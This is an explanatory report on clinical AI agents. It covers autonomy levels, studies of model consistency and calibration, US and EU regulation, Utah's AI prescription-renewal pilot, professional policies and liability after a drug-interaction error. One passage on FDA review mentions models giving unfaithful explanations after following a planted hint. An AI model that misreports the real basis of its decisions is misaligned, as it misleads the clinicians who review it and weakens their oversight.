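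| The confidence figures are accurate | Of the changes with a stated confidence of 95% or more, 98% were correct | There were too few low-confidence cases to judge |
| Staff can reverse an error | A pharmacist can restore the dose within a day, and patients have a blood sugar test after four weeks | Some patients will miss the test |

The first remaining risk is larger than it may seem, because a clinic that observes no serious errors in *n* cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 1,200 cases that is one in 400, so a clinic group that makes 4,000 such changes a year could seriously harm up to ten patients annually.

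Liu and Liu also propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions that justified it no longer hold. For instance, if the vendor replaced the backbone model, the clinic could return the metformin task to A2 until it had repeated the tests.

The scheme is untested. Liu and Liu applied it to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios to illustrate their reasoning, which does not show that the classification is reliable or that delegated action is safe. Independent researchers still need to measure whether different people assign the same level to the same system, how much work the documents take, and what happens to patients. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also places the critical transition between advice and delegated execution, but its framework has not been validated empirically either.

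### When advice works as a decision

One objection is that formal levels don't capture how much influence a system actually has. If a physician approves every metformin draft without reading it, the A2 system determines the doses just as an A3 system would. Displaying, ranking, voting and setting a threshold can all count as A1, although they affected the man's care very differently.

Some evidence suggests that greater autonomy does not always mean greater influence on clinical decisions. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) classified 557 "skills", packages that equip an agent for a particular task, by autonomy and clinical impact. The largest category at the third of its five autonomy levels contained 110 skills that carry out limited digital tasks, such as writing summaries or assessments. These skills can influence a clinical decision without acting physically.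 Another 29 skills were at the higher fourth level but had no clinical impact, so a hospital that looked only at autonomy would worry more about them than about the 110 that can influence decisions.

Liu and Liu respond by describing decision influence separately from the level, along with how far ahead the system acts and whether its scope can adapt. The clinic could therefore record its metformin system as A1 with high influence. They also require approval at A2 to be informed, so signing an unread draft would not qualify. Utah's draft legislation similarly requires a clinician to evaluate the specific output for the specific person, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

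This response works only if someone measures how much the recommendations influence physicians, and the acceptance rate is a poor measure. Physicians who accept every recommendation may have stopped thinking, or the recommendations may all be right. A better test would hide the recommendation from physicians for a random half of the patients. If physicians halved the dose for 90% of patients when they saw the recommendation and for 60% when they did not, the recommendation's influence would be 30 percentage points.

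The formal level is still worth recording because an engineer can establish it by checking the software's permissions, whereas measuring influence requires a study, and influence can change as staff get used to the system. But if a hospital bases its safeguards only on the formal level, a vendor can avoid them by adding an approval button that staff always press.

### Does the same case get the same answer?

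A language model's output should be stable before it carries the weight of a decision. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models distinguishes repeatability (agreement under identical conditions) from reproducibility (agreement under specified changes in conditions, such as a different user).

In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatability of four models' choices on 107 real cases of liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancer from a Korean hospital. They gave each model the summary prepared for the hospital's tumour board and asked it, in four separate sessions, to choose surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance or further evaluation.

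| Model | Later answers that differed from the first | First answer matched the board | Most frequent answer matched the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 67.3% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 68.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 48.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 72.9% | 69.3% |

Two physicians asking the same question about the same patient could thus get different treatment recommendations in between one in eight and three in ten cases. The ranking of the models also depends on whether the first or the most frequent answer counts. (The last column leaves out cases where no single answer was most frequent.) The match with the board is less impressive because the board chose chemotherapy for 77 patients, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched it 72.0% of the time.

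Other studies found similar variation. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, three runs agreed fully in 61 of 90 case-guideline pairs. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* put four difficult hospital decisions to several models five times each, and individual models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time.

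A model's average score can hide how much its scores on the same case vary. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* scored models on 54 cases in three rounds. GPT-5.1's average was unremarkable, but its scores on the same case had a standard deviation of 2.69 points on a 15-point scale, about twice that of the next most variable model. On one case, its scores differed by 11 points.

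Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence of stability in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* They gave 12 models 50 ethical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, and repeated every question ten times. In 82% of the dilemmas, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. Answers may have been more stable than in the cancer cases partly because there were two options instead of five, which left fewer ways for an answer to change.

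This consistency has a drawback. On 24 of the dilemmas, neither option had the support of more than 70% of 25 physicians, yet a model's answers varied no more on these than on the others. A hospital that used one model for everyone would apply one view to all its patients, whereas a patient who saw several doctors might hear both.

### Does the wording change the answer?

Repeating an identical question is an easier test than clinical use, where two clinicians rarely describe a patient in the same words. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite cases in a more emotional or more uncertain tone, or with the patient's gender changed or removed. Models and physicians then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and physicians 90.5%.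 GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the tone was more emotional.

Some rewrites may have changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the majority of physicians gave the same advice before and after the rewrite. Accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, while it rose by 0.8 for the physicians. This comparison is biased in the physicians' favor because it includes only cases where their majority advice stayed the same. All five models in the study are now old.

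Newer models seem to handle rewording better, at least on simple tasks. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) used four equivalent prompts to ask models whether a chest X-ray with its accompanying text was normal. Chance-corrected agreement between the prompts was 0.95 for GPT-5 and 0.96 for Gemini 3 Pro in one experiment, and about 0.75 for both in the other. The weakest model, Janus-Pro, scored 0.24 and 0.05.

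A model's answers can stay the same across different wordings and still be based on the wrong evidence. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18% when Restrepo and colleagues replaced the text with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, but only to 82% when they replaced the X-ray instead. A clinic that tested only different wordings would not discover that the model was barely using the image.

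The way a patient phrases a question can also affect a model's answer. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments, using the same trial summaries. They found that positive or negative phrasing alone could change a model's conclusion about the evidence.

When researchers turned written cases into conversations and summaries in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians changed their advice on home care and on tests or referrals more often than the models did. A fair standard for a model is therefore how much clinicians vary on the same task, rather than perfect consistency.

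A consistent answer can still be wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma 2 chose the same wrong answer under all five styles of prompt on 77 of 200 exam questions. A clinician who checked one of these answers by asking again in different words would have become more confident in a mistake.

### Do confidence figures match accuracy?

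A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. The clinic's threshold for metformin depends on good calibration, because the clinic uses the model's stated confidence to decide whether a physician sees the case.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort *n* answers into *M* groups by stated confidence and calculate

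$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |*Bₘ*| is the number of answers in group *m*, acc is the share that were correct, and conf is their average stated confidence. ECE is zero, the best possible score, when conf equals acc in every group. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 70% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

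*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely six models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on 2,000 medical exam questions. The average calibration error ranged from 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Averaged across models, the error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a confidence threshold that works in one specialty may be unsafe in another.

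Results for one task may not hold for another. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of autoimmune diseases that cause blisters in the mouth, Claude Opus 4.7 had an error of 0.25 and Gemini Pro 3 had an error of 0.08. Boie and colleagues tested different versions of the two vendors' models and found the opposite order.

A confidence threshold can fail even when a model's ECE is low. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its stated confidence cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* found that when Gemini read heart tracings for signs of a blocked artery, its stated confidence averaged 93.9% for correct readings and 92.7% for wrong ones. The median for wrong readings was 95%, so at least half of them would have passed a 90% threshold.

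Models also differ in how readily they commit to an action when the evidence is incomplete. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on 1,586 items based on US cancer guidelines. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended an unsafe step or committed too early on about 21% of items, compared with 4 to 8% for the other seven. The more cautious models more often mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but failed to choose it. Erring toward caution is probably safer when a system can act by itself, although a delay can also harm a patient.

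### Does it work on the local patients?

Good results elsewhere do not show that a system will work in a particular clinic. Jo and colleagues cite a widely used commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent test at one hospital, the model performed much worse than its developer's data had suggested.

Local performance can change even when the system's error rates do not. The metformin system might have to distinguish a lasting decline in kidney function from a temporary one. If it recognises 90% of lasting declines and 90% of temporary ones, and 30% of a clinic's flagged patients have a lasting decline, the share of its "lasting" verdicts that are correct is

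$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 79\%$$

In a clinic where only 5% have a lasting decline, perhaps because it sees many patients with short illnesses, the same calculation gives 32%, so about two thirds of the dose changes there would be based on a mistaken verdict.

A clinic therefore needs results from its own patients, and new results whenever the model changes. Jo and colleagues recommend fixing the model's version and retesting it periodically. Collecting enough cases is hard for small clinics. A clinic that sees 100 suitable patients a year would need 12 years to collect the 1,200 in the example safety case, so it would have to pool its data with similar clinics or keep requiring a physician to approve every change.

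## What do regulators and professional bodies require before an AI system may act?

A clinic can choose to require a physician's approval for every dose change, but it usually can't drop that requirement on its own authority. Device law, licensing law and, in Europe, the AI Act set binding limits on what a system may do. Regulators also publish guidance on how they interpret the law. A company may depart from that guidance, at the risk that the regulator later disagrees. Professional bodies such as the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, adopt policies that outsiders don't have to follow, and lobby to have those policies written into law.

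### When US law treats decision support as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker then usually needs the FDA's permission to sell the software, and the evidence required depends on the software's risk. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's current guidance on this exemption is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA calls exempt software "non-device" decision support and regulates the rest as devices.

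The statute exempts software only if it meets all four conditions. The table applies them to the four-agent system that recommended an antibiotic to the woman on warfarin.

| Condition in the statute | The system in the warfarin case |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment | Met, because the laboratory agent reads finished results |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a guideline | Met |
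| It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations | Probably met, although it recommends only one drug |
| It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it | Doubtful |

The condition on images rules out several of the research systems described earlier. MedRAX reads chest X-rays and CPathAgent reads pathology slides, so both would probably be devices if sold for clinical use. If a larger team of agents includes one that reads images, at least that part of the system would be a device.

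Recommending a single drug is a problem because the FDA used to expect exempt software to offer the professional a choice. Hooper Lundy reports that, under the 2026 guidance, the agency won't enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The statute itself has not changed. Several antibiotics can treat a urinary infection, so the enforcement policy might not cover the warfarin system.

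The exemption covers only advice to a professional. It does not cover a system that itself sends prescriptions to the pharmacy (A3 in Liu and Liu's scheme) or software that advises patients directly.

### Can a physician review the basis of a multi-agent recommendation?

Independent review is the hardest condition to apply. According to Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm.

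A vendor could do all this for the warfarin system and the physician would still miss the error. The labelling would state that the system needs a current list of medicines, but not that the records agent had taken this patient's list from an old discharge letter. The FDA's earlier 2022 guidance also recommended that the output point out missing or unexpected patient data, which is closer to what this physician needed. A paragraph that gave the source and date of each claim would make the strongest case for exemption.

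It is less clear whether the physician must also be able to see the messages between the agents. The more natural reading seems to be that a vendor must show the evidence for a recommendation but not the agents' messages, because the statute refers to the basis of the recommendation, not the process behind it. Physicians routinely judge a colleague's recommendation in this way, by the evidence for it, without knowing how the colleague arrived at it. Still, one could argue that the records agent's summary is part of the basis, because the treatment agent worked from it.

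However, a system can then pass with an unfaithful explanation, like those that models gave after following a planted hint. A physician who reviewed such an explanation would not see the real basis for the system's decision.

The test also depends on what the vendor intends. Software designed for independent review can remain exempt even if physicians approve everything without reading it. The FDA can infer intent from a product's design and marketing, so advertising one-click approval would weaken a vendor's case for exemption.

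In 2022 the FDA held that software for time-critical decisions did more than support a professional and so could not be exempt. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now considers urgency under the independent-review condition, because a hurried clinician may be unable to check the basis for the software's output. Covington expects little to change in practice. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is, and that one passage of the new guidance still follows the old approach, perhaps by oversight.

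Covington points out that the FDA has not defined "time-critical", and emergency departments see both urgent and less urgent cases. A physician treating a simple urinary infection has time to open the discharge letter. If the infection has spread to the blood, she may have to give an antibiotic within the hour. The same software could therefore be exempt for one patient and a device for the next, so a vendor selling to emergency departments would be unwise to count on the exemption.

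### The FDA and generative or agentic systems

FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the January 2026 guidance as a way to promote AI innovation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, observe that the text never specifically mentions AI and that the agency issued it without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Covington adds that the guidance does not cover software for patients either. The FDA published it on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January with the version now in force.

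No federal rule deals specifically with clinical agents. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reported in October that industry groups were writing their own guidance because there was no federal regulation. In November 2024, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed devices that use generative AI, and a year later it discussed such devices for mental health. The committee gives the FDA expert advice, which does not bind the agency. The AMA has since asked the FDA to base its oversight on a product's risk.

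An agent that qualifies as a device must still satisfy the ordinary device rules, which are hard to apply to software that its maker keeps changing. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The maker describes future changes and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without returning to the agency each time. A vendor could use such a plan to update the treatment agent's guideline library. Replacing the backbone model would be harder to cover, because the vendor would have to predict how a model that may not exist yet will behave in four roles at once.

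### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law in the European Union, but the rules that matter most for clinical agents do not apply yet. An AI system is "high-risk" under Article 6(1) if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by certain EU product laws, and if those laws require an outside body to assess it. One of these laws, the Medical Device Regulation, puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, and devices in those classes need an outside assessment.

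Most clinical agents sold in Europe will therefore be high-risk, including those that only give advice. EU law has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that lets a physician review the basis for its recommendations. If the warfarin system showed its sources clearly, it might not need the FDA's permission, but in Europe it would need an outside assessment and have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

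The Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, usually the hospital.

| Duty | What the Act requires | In the warfarin case |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The system automatically records events throughout its life, and provider and deployer keep the logs they control for at least six months | The log should help investigators trace the outdated list |
| Transparency | The deployer can interpret the output, and the instructions state the system's accuracy, limits and known risks | The instructions should warn that an interaction check is only as good as the list of medicines |
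| Human oversight | A trained person with authority can understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override the output and stop the system | The physician can reject the antibiotic, and someone at the hospital can switch the system off |

The Act requires a log of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it does not list the messages, documents and tool results that a multi-agent system must save. A vendor might argue that saving each agent's output is enough, but in experiments on failed runs, investigators' tools found the faulty step much less often when they had only the outputs. The six-month retention period is also short for medicine, where a missed cancer may take years to appear, although national rules on medical records may require hospitals to keep some of this material longer.

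The Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risk, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't require a person to approve each case. A vendor could therefore argue that a clinic oversees its metformin system adequately by setting limits, reviewing a sample of its decisions and keeping the power to stop it. The outside assessors will have to decide whether that is enough for a drug that can harm patients.

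Parliament and member states have postponed these duties, which the original Act would have applied to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III. That annex includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so the earlier date may matter for a tool like the one Microsoft plans to test in waiting rooms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also bans further uses of AI and gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

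Systems already on the market when the duties begin come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. This gives vendors a reason to launch before August 2028 and to change little afterwards. It also matters whether a new backbone model counts as a significant change. For a multi-agent system it probably should, because every agent may then behave differently.

The Omnibus kept medical devices in the high-risk regime, but the high-risk rules might never apply to them in their present form. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* describes a separate proposal, from the European Commission's health department, to take medical devices out of the regime unless the Commission later brings them back in. That proposal and the Omnibus were both still under negotiation when DQS wrote. Meanwhile, the Medical Device Regulation already applies, so a vendor can't sell a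 clinical agent as a device without meeting its requirements.

### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation is another binding law that already restricts systems that act without a person. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A changed prescription probably has such effects. Such a decision may use health data only if the patient has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. A European clinic that let its system halve metformin doses by itself would therefore probably need each patient's explicit consent.

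A physician's signature may not exempt an AI recommendation from the rule on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan. The case did not involve medicine, but if the same reasoning applies there, a recommendation that physicians almost always follow could be an automated decision even though a physician formally makes the choice. The rule would then be one of the few legal rules that depend on how much weight an output carries in practice.

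### Utah's prescription renewals

The best-known attempt to let an AI system act is in Utah, which in January 2026 allowed Doctronic, a health technology company, to use AI to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the country's first state-approved programme in which an AI system legally takes part in renewal decisions.

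The legal basis is a "regulatory mitigation agreement" between Doctronic and Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Under set conditions, the agreement gives Doctronic temporary relief from some state rules, but it creates no general right for other companies. Such agreements last one to three years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Utah can't waive federal law, so the agreement doesn't settle whether the software is a medical device.

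The AI system in Utah's pilot can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the medicine, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot permits 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The programme excludes high-risk medicines. Before renewing a prescription, the system verifies the patient's identity, checks for reasons not to give the drug, and passes uncertain cases to a clinician, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients.

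The pilot was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare reported on it, and physicians were still checking the AI's work, although many reports call the renewals autonomous. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle described it as having "doctors in the loop". This phase resembles a system that drafts prescriptions for physicians to approve. The delegated phase would begin when physicians stop checking each case.

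### What the Utah results show

The state published results from the first five months in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time, Fierce Healthcare reports. The share of all requests in which the system wanted to renew and the physician disagreed is therefore

$$0.72 \times (1 - 0.91) \approx 6.5\%$$

Without physician review, the system would have approved about six or seven of every 100 renewal requests despite objections a physician would have raised. Not all of these renewals would have caused harm, since a physician may only have wanted a blood test first or a shorter renewal. Judging the risk requires knowing how serious each disagreement was and whether the physician or the system was right.

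The figures also come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. If the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view, they may have agreed with it more readily. A stronger test would have independent physicians decide the same requests without seeing the recommendation.

Reviewing 250 patients can't rule out rare harm either. If none of them suffered a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%, by the rule used earlier for metformin. A review of this size is enough to detect a system that fails often, but not one that causes one serious injury per 500 renewals.

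Doctronic also relied on an earlier study. In July 2025 it reported that its AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five urgent-care telehealth cases and chose a treatment plan in line with the clinician's in 99%. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), these data helped persuade the state. The data come from the company and concern new complaints, whereas a renewal raises different questions, such as whether a drug that suited the patient last year still does.

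### Arguments over the pilot

The main argument for the pilot is that it could improve access to care. Patients who can't get or afford an appointment may run out of medicine, which can be dangerous for someone with high blood pressure or depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* cites clinician shortages and cost as barriers that the programme addresses, and calls it a measured step. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that delegating routine, guideline-based renewals could relieve clinicians of repetitive work and reduce gaps in treatment.

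This argument changes what the system should be compared with. Suppose 15 of every 100 patients who request a renewal would otherwise go without their medicine for a month. If a system renews most of their prescriptions on time and makes a questionable renewal for six or seven other patients, it could easily do more good than harm, depending on the drugs. If nearly all 100 patients could have reached a physician the same week, the same error rate would be hard to justify. The published agreement rates cannot settle this because they don't show how many patients would have gone without their medicine.

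The people who license human prescribers objected to Utah's AI prescribing pilot. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the AI office in April about the pilot, which had raised safety concerns from the start. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of medical licensing said the pilot had blindsided them. Their complaint is partly about procedure, but the board also disciplines physicians for careless prescribing, so it knows a good deal about how renewals go wrong.

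In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered whether to require that an AI system have access to the patient's health record from an ordinary in-person provider. Without that record, the system could miss a recent prescription, as happened in the warfarin case. The memorandum also looks at the information clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions, which is a fair comparison because clinicians also often work from incomplete records. But a physician who knows the patient may remember last month's hospital stay, while software without access to health records will have the same gap for every patient.

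### The wider case for autonomy

Supporters of autonomy can argue for more of it than Utah has allowed. If a physician must approve every action, the number of available physicians limits how many patients a system can help, so the requirement limits care most where doctors are scarce. Approval could even make care worse if a system is more accurate than the physician checking it, because the physician will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. MAI-DxO's lead over physicians on simulated emergency cases suggests that this could happen for diagnosis, although it is not evidence that a system can act safely on real patients. Jia and colleagues' proposal to divide the work by patient could provide some of the benefit while leaving difficult cases to clinicians.

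The most ambitious legal proposal is the AI Clinical Services Act, a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes version 2.1, which the institute posted in September 2026. The bill is advocacy, and earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa.

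The bill would let a state license a company to provide clinical services through AI. At the highest level, the AI could "diagnose, treat, triage, or prescribe" without human supervision of each case. A new provider would first get a two-year provisional licence, then a full one when its performance matched or exceeded that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". A patient who relied on the service would have a provider–patient relationship with it.

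The bill has three attractions. It compares the AI with human clinicians and doesn't expect it to be perfect. It also makes the company a provider, so the company could not easily claim that its system was only advising a physician who never looked at the case. The provisional period would also produce evidence from real patients, which the field badly lacks.

The proposal's weak point is how a company gets its first licence. If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. The FDA, by contrast, does not clear a device just because a deadline has passed. The states with the fewest experts would be the most likely to miss the deadline, so the least checked systems would tend to start where regulators were least able to supervise them. Supporters could reply that patients also suffer when an understaffed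 agency lets applications wait for years. Regulators would also need a method for applying the performance standard, because courts apply "reasonably prudent" to one clinician's conduct, and a regulator would have to turn it into error rates for a whole group of patients.

### The American Medical Association

The AMA takes nearly the opposite position on who should be in charge. According to the AMA, its delegates adopted policies at their June 2026 annual meeting stating that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. The policies call for transparency, accountability and physician oversight whenever AI is used in patient care. They have no legal force, but they commit the AMA's leaders to lobby for laws.

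One AMA resolution, reproduced in Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), calls for laws under which AI tools work with a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician". It also calls for the tools to have auditable data demonstrating their safety and efficacy, and to be subject to rules on liability and documentation. The resolution grew out of a Texas Medical Association policy that opposed AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool, according to the association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

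How much an AI system may do depends on what "direction" means. In many hospitals, pharmacists adjust doses under a protocol that a physician signed in advance, and this is accepted as physician direction. If a standing protocol is enough, the clinic's metformin system could qualify because it has fixed limits and a list of cases reserved for a physician. If the treating physician must direct each use, the system could only draft prescriptions, and Utah's pilot could not move past its first phase. The AMA's rejection of autonomous decision-makers suggests the stricter reading.

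The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* calls for decision support tools to give physicians enough information to make sound decisions. Depending on the tool, this may include the sources behind a recommendation and a grade for the strength of the medical evidence. That would help with the independent-review test, but a grade for the evidence behind an antibiotic would not have revealed the missing warfarin.

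The AMA's position on licences has become firmer over the year. A resolution proposed for the June meeting, which cited Doctronic, asked the AMA to draft a law to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The delegates adopted a text that only asked the AMA to study the licensing of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. By November, the AMA had a new policy against licensing AI as physicians, according to its *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

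In October, between those two meetings, the AMA published a governance framework for agents that take on clinical functions. Under its principle, Vaidya reports, an agent may perform such functions only if evidence supports it and its performance stays high. The framework's four guiding questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. Like the June policies, the framework is not binding.

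The framework allows more autonomy than the June policies because it makes an agent's authority depend on evidence. An agent shown to perform well on metformin doses might be authorised for that task and no other. This is close to Liu and Liu's approach of assigning a level to each task. Like the Cicero bill, the framework would allow an agent more authority after good performance, but the AMA wants evidence before an agent takes on a clinical function, whereas the bill would let a company begin on a provisional licence and gather the evidence while its agent treats patients.

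A hospital could use the framework's questions without waiting for a law. The metformin clinic's scope of practice already covers the questions about tasks and situations, but it does not name anyone accountable to the patient for a wrong dose. The framework's question about accountability would reveal this gap, which the AMA's separate framework on liability also addresses.

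## Who answers when a patient is harmed?

The AMA's liability framework deals with physicians, developers and health organisations in general, but a court has to decide who pays one injured patient. Suppose a physician signs the plan that the four agents drafted, and the woman on warfarin takes the antibiotic. Six days later she bleeds into her brain and survives with a weak right arm. She can sue the physician, the hospital and the developer, but she has to prove something different against each. The table gives the usual position in the United States, though details vary by state.

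| Defendant | What the patient has to prove | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | The physician was less careful than a reasonable physician would have been, and this caused the bleed | What the physician saw on the screen and asked the patient |
| Hospital | An employee was negligent, or the hospital was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring the system | Earlier incidents and the hospital's response to them |
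| Developer | The product was defective, and the defect caused the bleed | Reruns of the case with a safer design |

### The physician's negligence

The claim against the physician is fairly strong and has little to do with AI. Because many people with an irregular heartbeat take a blood thinner, a careful physician would ask a 74-year-old with that condition about her medicines before prescribing this antibiotic. The physician could reply that doctors rely on interaction-checking software every day and that the hospital had told staff this system read the whole record. A jury would hear experts on both sides testify about what a reasonable physician would have done.

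Their answer may change as AI spreads. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that AI was not yet part of the standard of care but might be soon. A physician could then be negligent for ignoring an AI system's correct warning, or for not using AI at all. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that liability experts have a more immediate concern that practices are adopting tools before they understand the terms they are accepting.

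The trace would help establish what the physician knew. It could show whether the date of the discharge letter appeared on her screen, whether she opened the letter, and how long she looked at the plan before signing. It would damage her defence if she signed after nine seconds, but support it if the screen showed "no known interactions" without a source.

A contribution score would not help establish the physician's negligence, because it compares the agents with one another, and her negligence depends on what she should have done with the paragraph in front of her. The trace also cannot show what would have happened if she had asked the patient about blood thinners. The patient would have to testify that she knew she was taking warfarin and would have told the physician.

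### The hospital's own fault and its employees' fault

An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so if the hospital employs the physician, it is also liable for her mistake. Many American emergency physicians work for outside firms, but courts often hold the hospital liable anyway if the patient reasonably believed the physician was hospital staff.

This rule does not apply to the records agent. In law, an agent is a person or organisation that acts on someone else's behalf, and a language model is neither. Some legal scholars would extend the rule so that a hospital is liable for its software as it is for its nurses. Without that change, the patient has to show that a particular person or the hospital itself was negligent.

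Attribution is much more useful for judging whether the hospital itself was careless, especially when it covers many cases. One trace shows that the records agent read an old letter from the hospital's files, but not that the hospital should have expected this. If an audit in March had traced 11 of 15 unsafe prescriptions to the records agent, and the hospital had changed nothing by August, when the woman came in, that would be strong evidence that the hospital knew of the danger and ignored it.

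A hospital that audits its agents therefore creates evidence against itself, which could discourage it from auditing. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 reduces this problem by keeping certain safety analyses out of court if hospitals prepare them for a registered patient safety organisation. But this means the woman might never learn of the March audit. The Act does not protect original patient records, so her lawyers would have a better chance of getting the trace.

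### The developer's product

In many states, a patient who sues over a product's design must describe a reasonable alternative that would have prevented the injury. A contribution score that compares the agent's original design with a changed one closely fits this legal question. The patient's expert could rerun the case with the vendor's original prompt, then again with an added instruction to prefer current prescriptions to old letters. Rerunning it without the records agent would prove much less, because nobody argues that the vendor should have sold the system without one.

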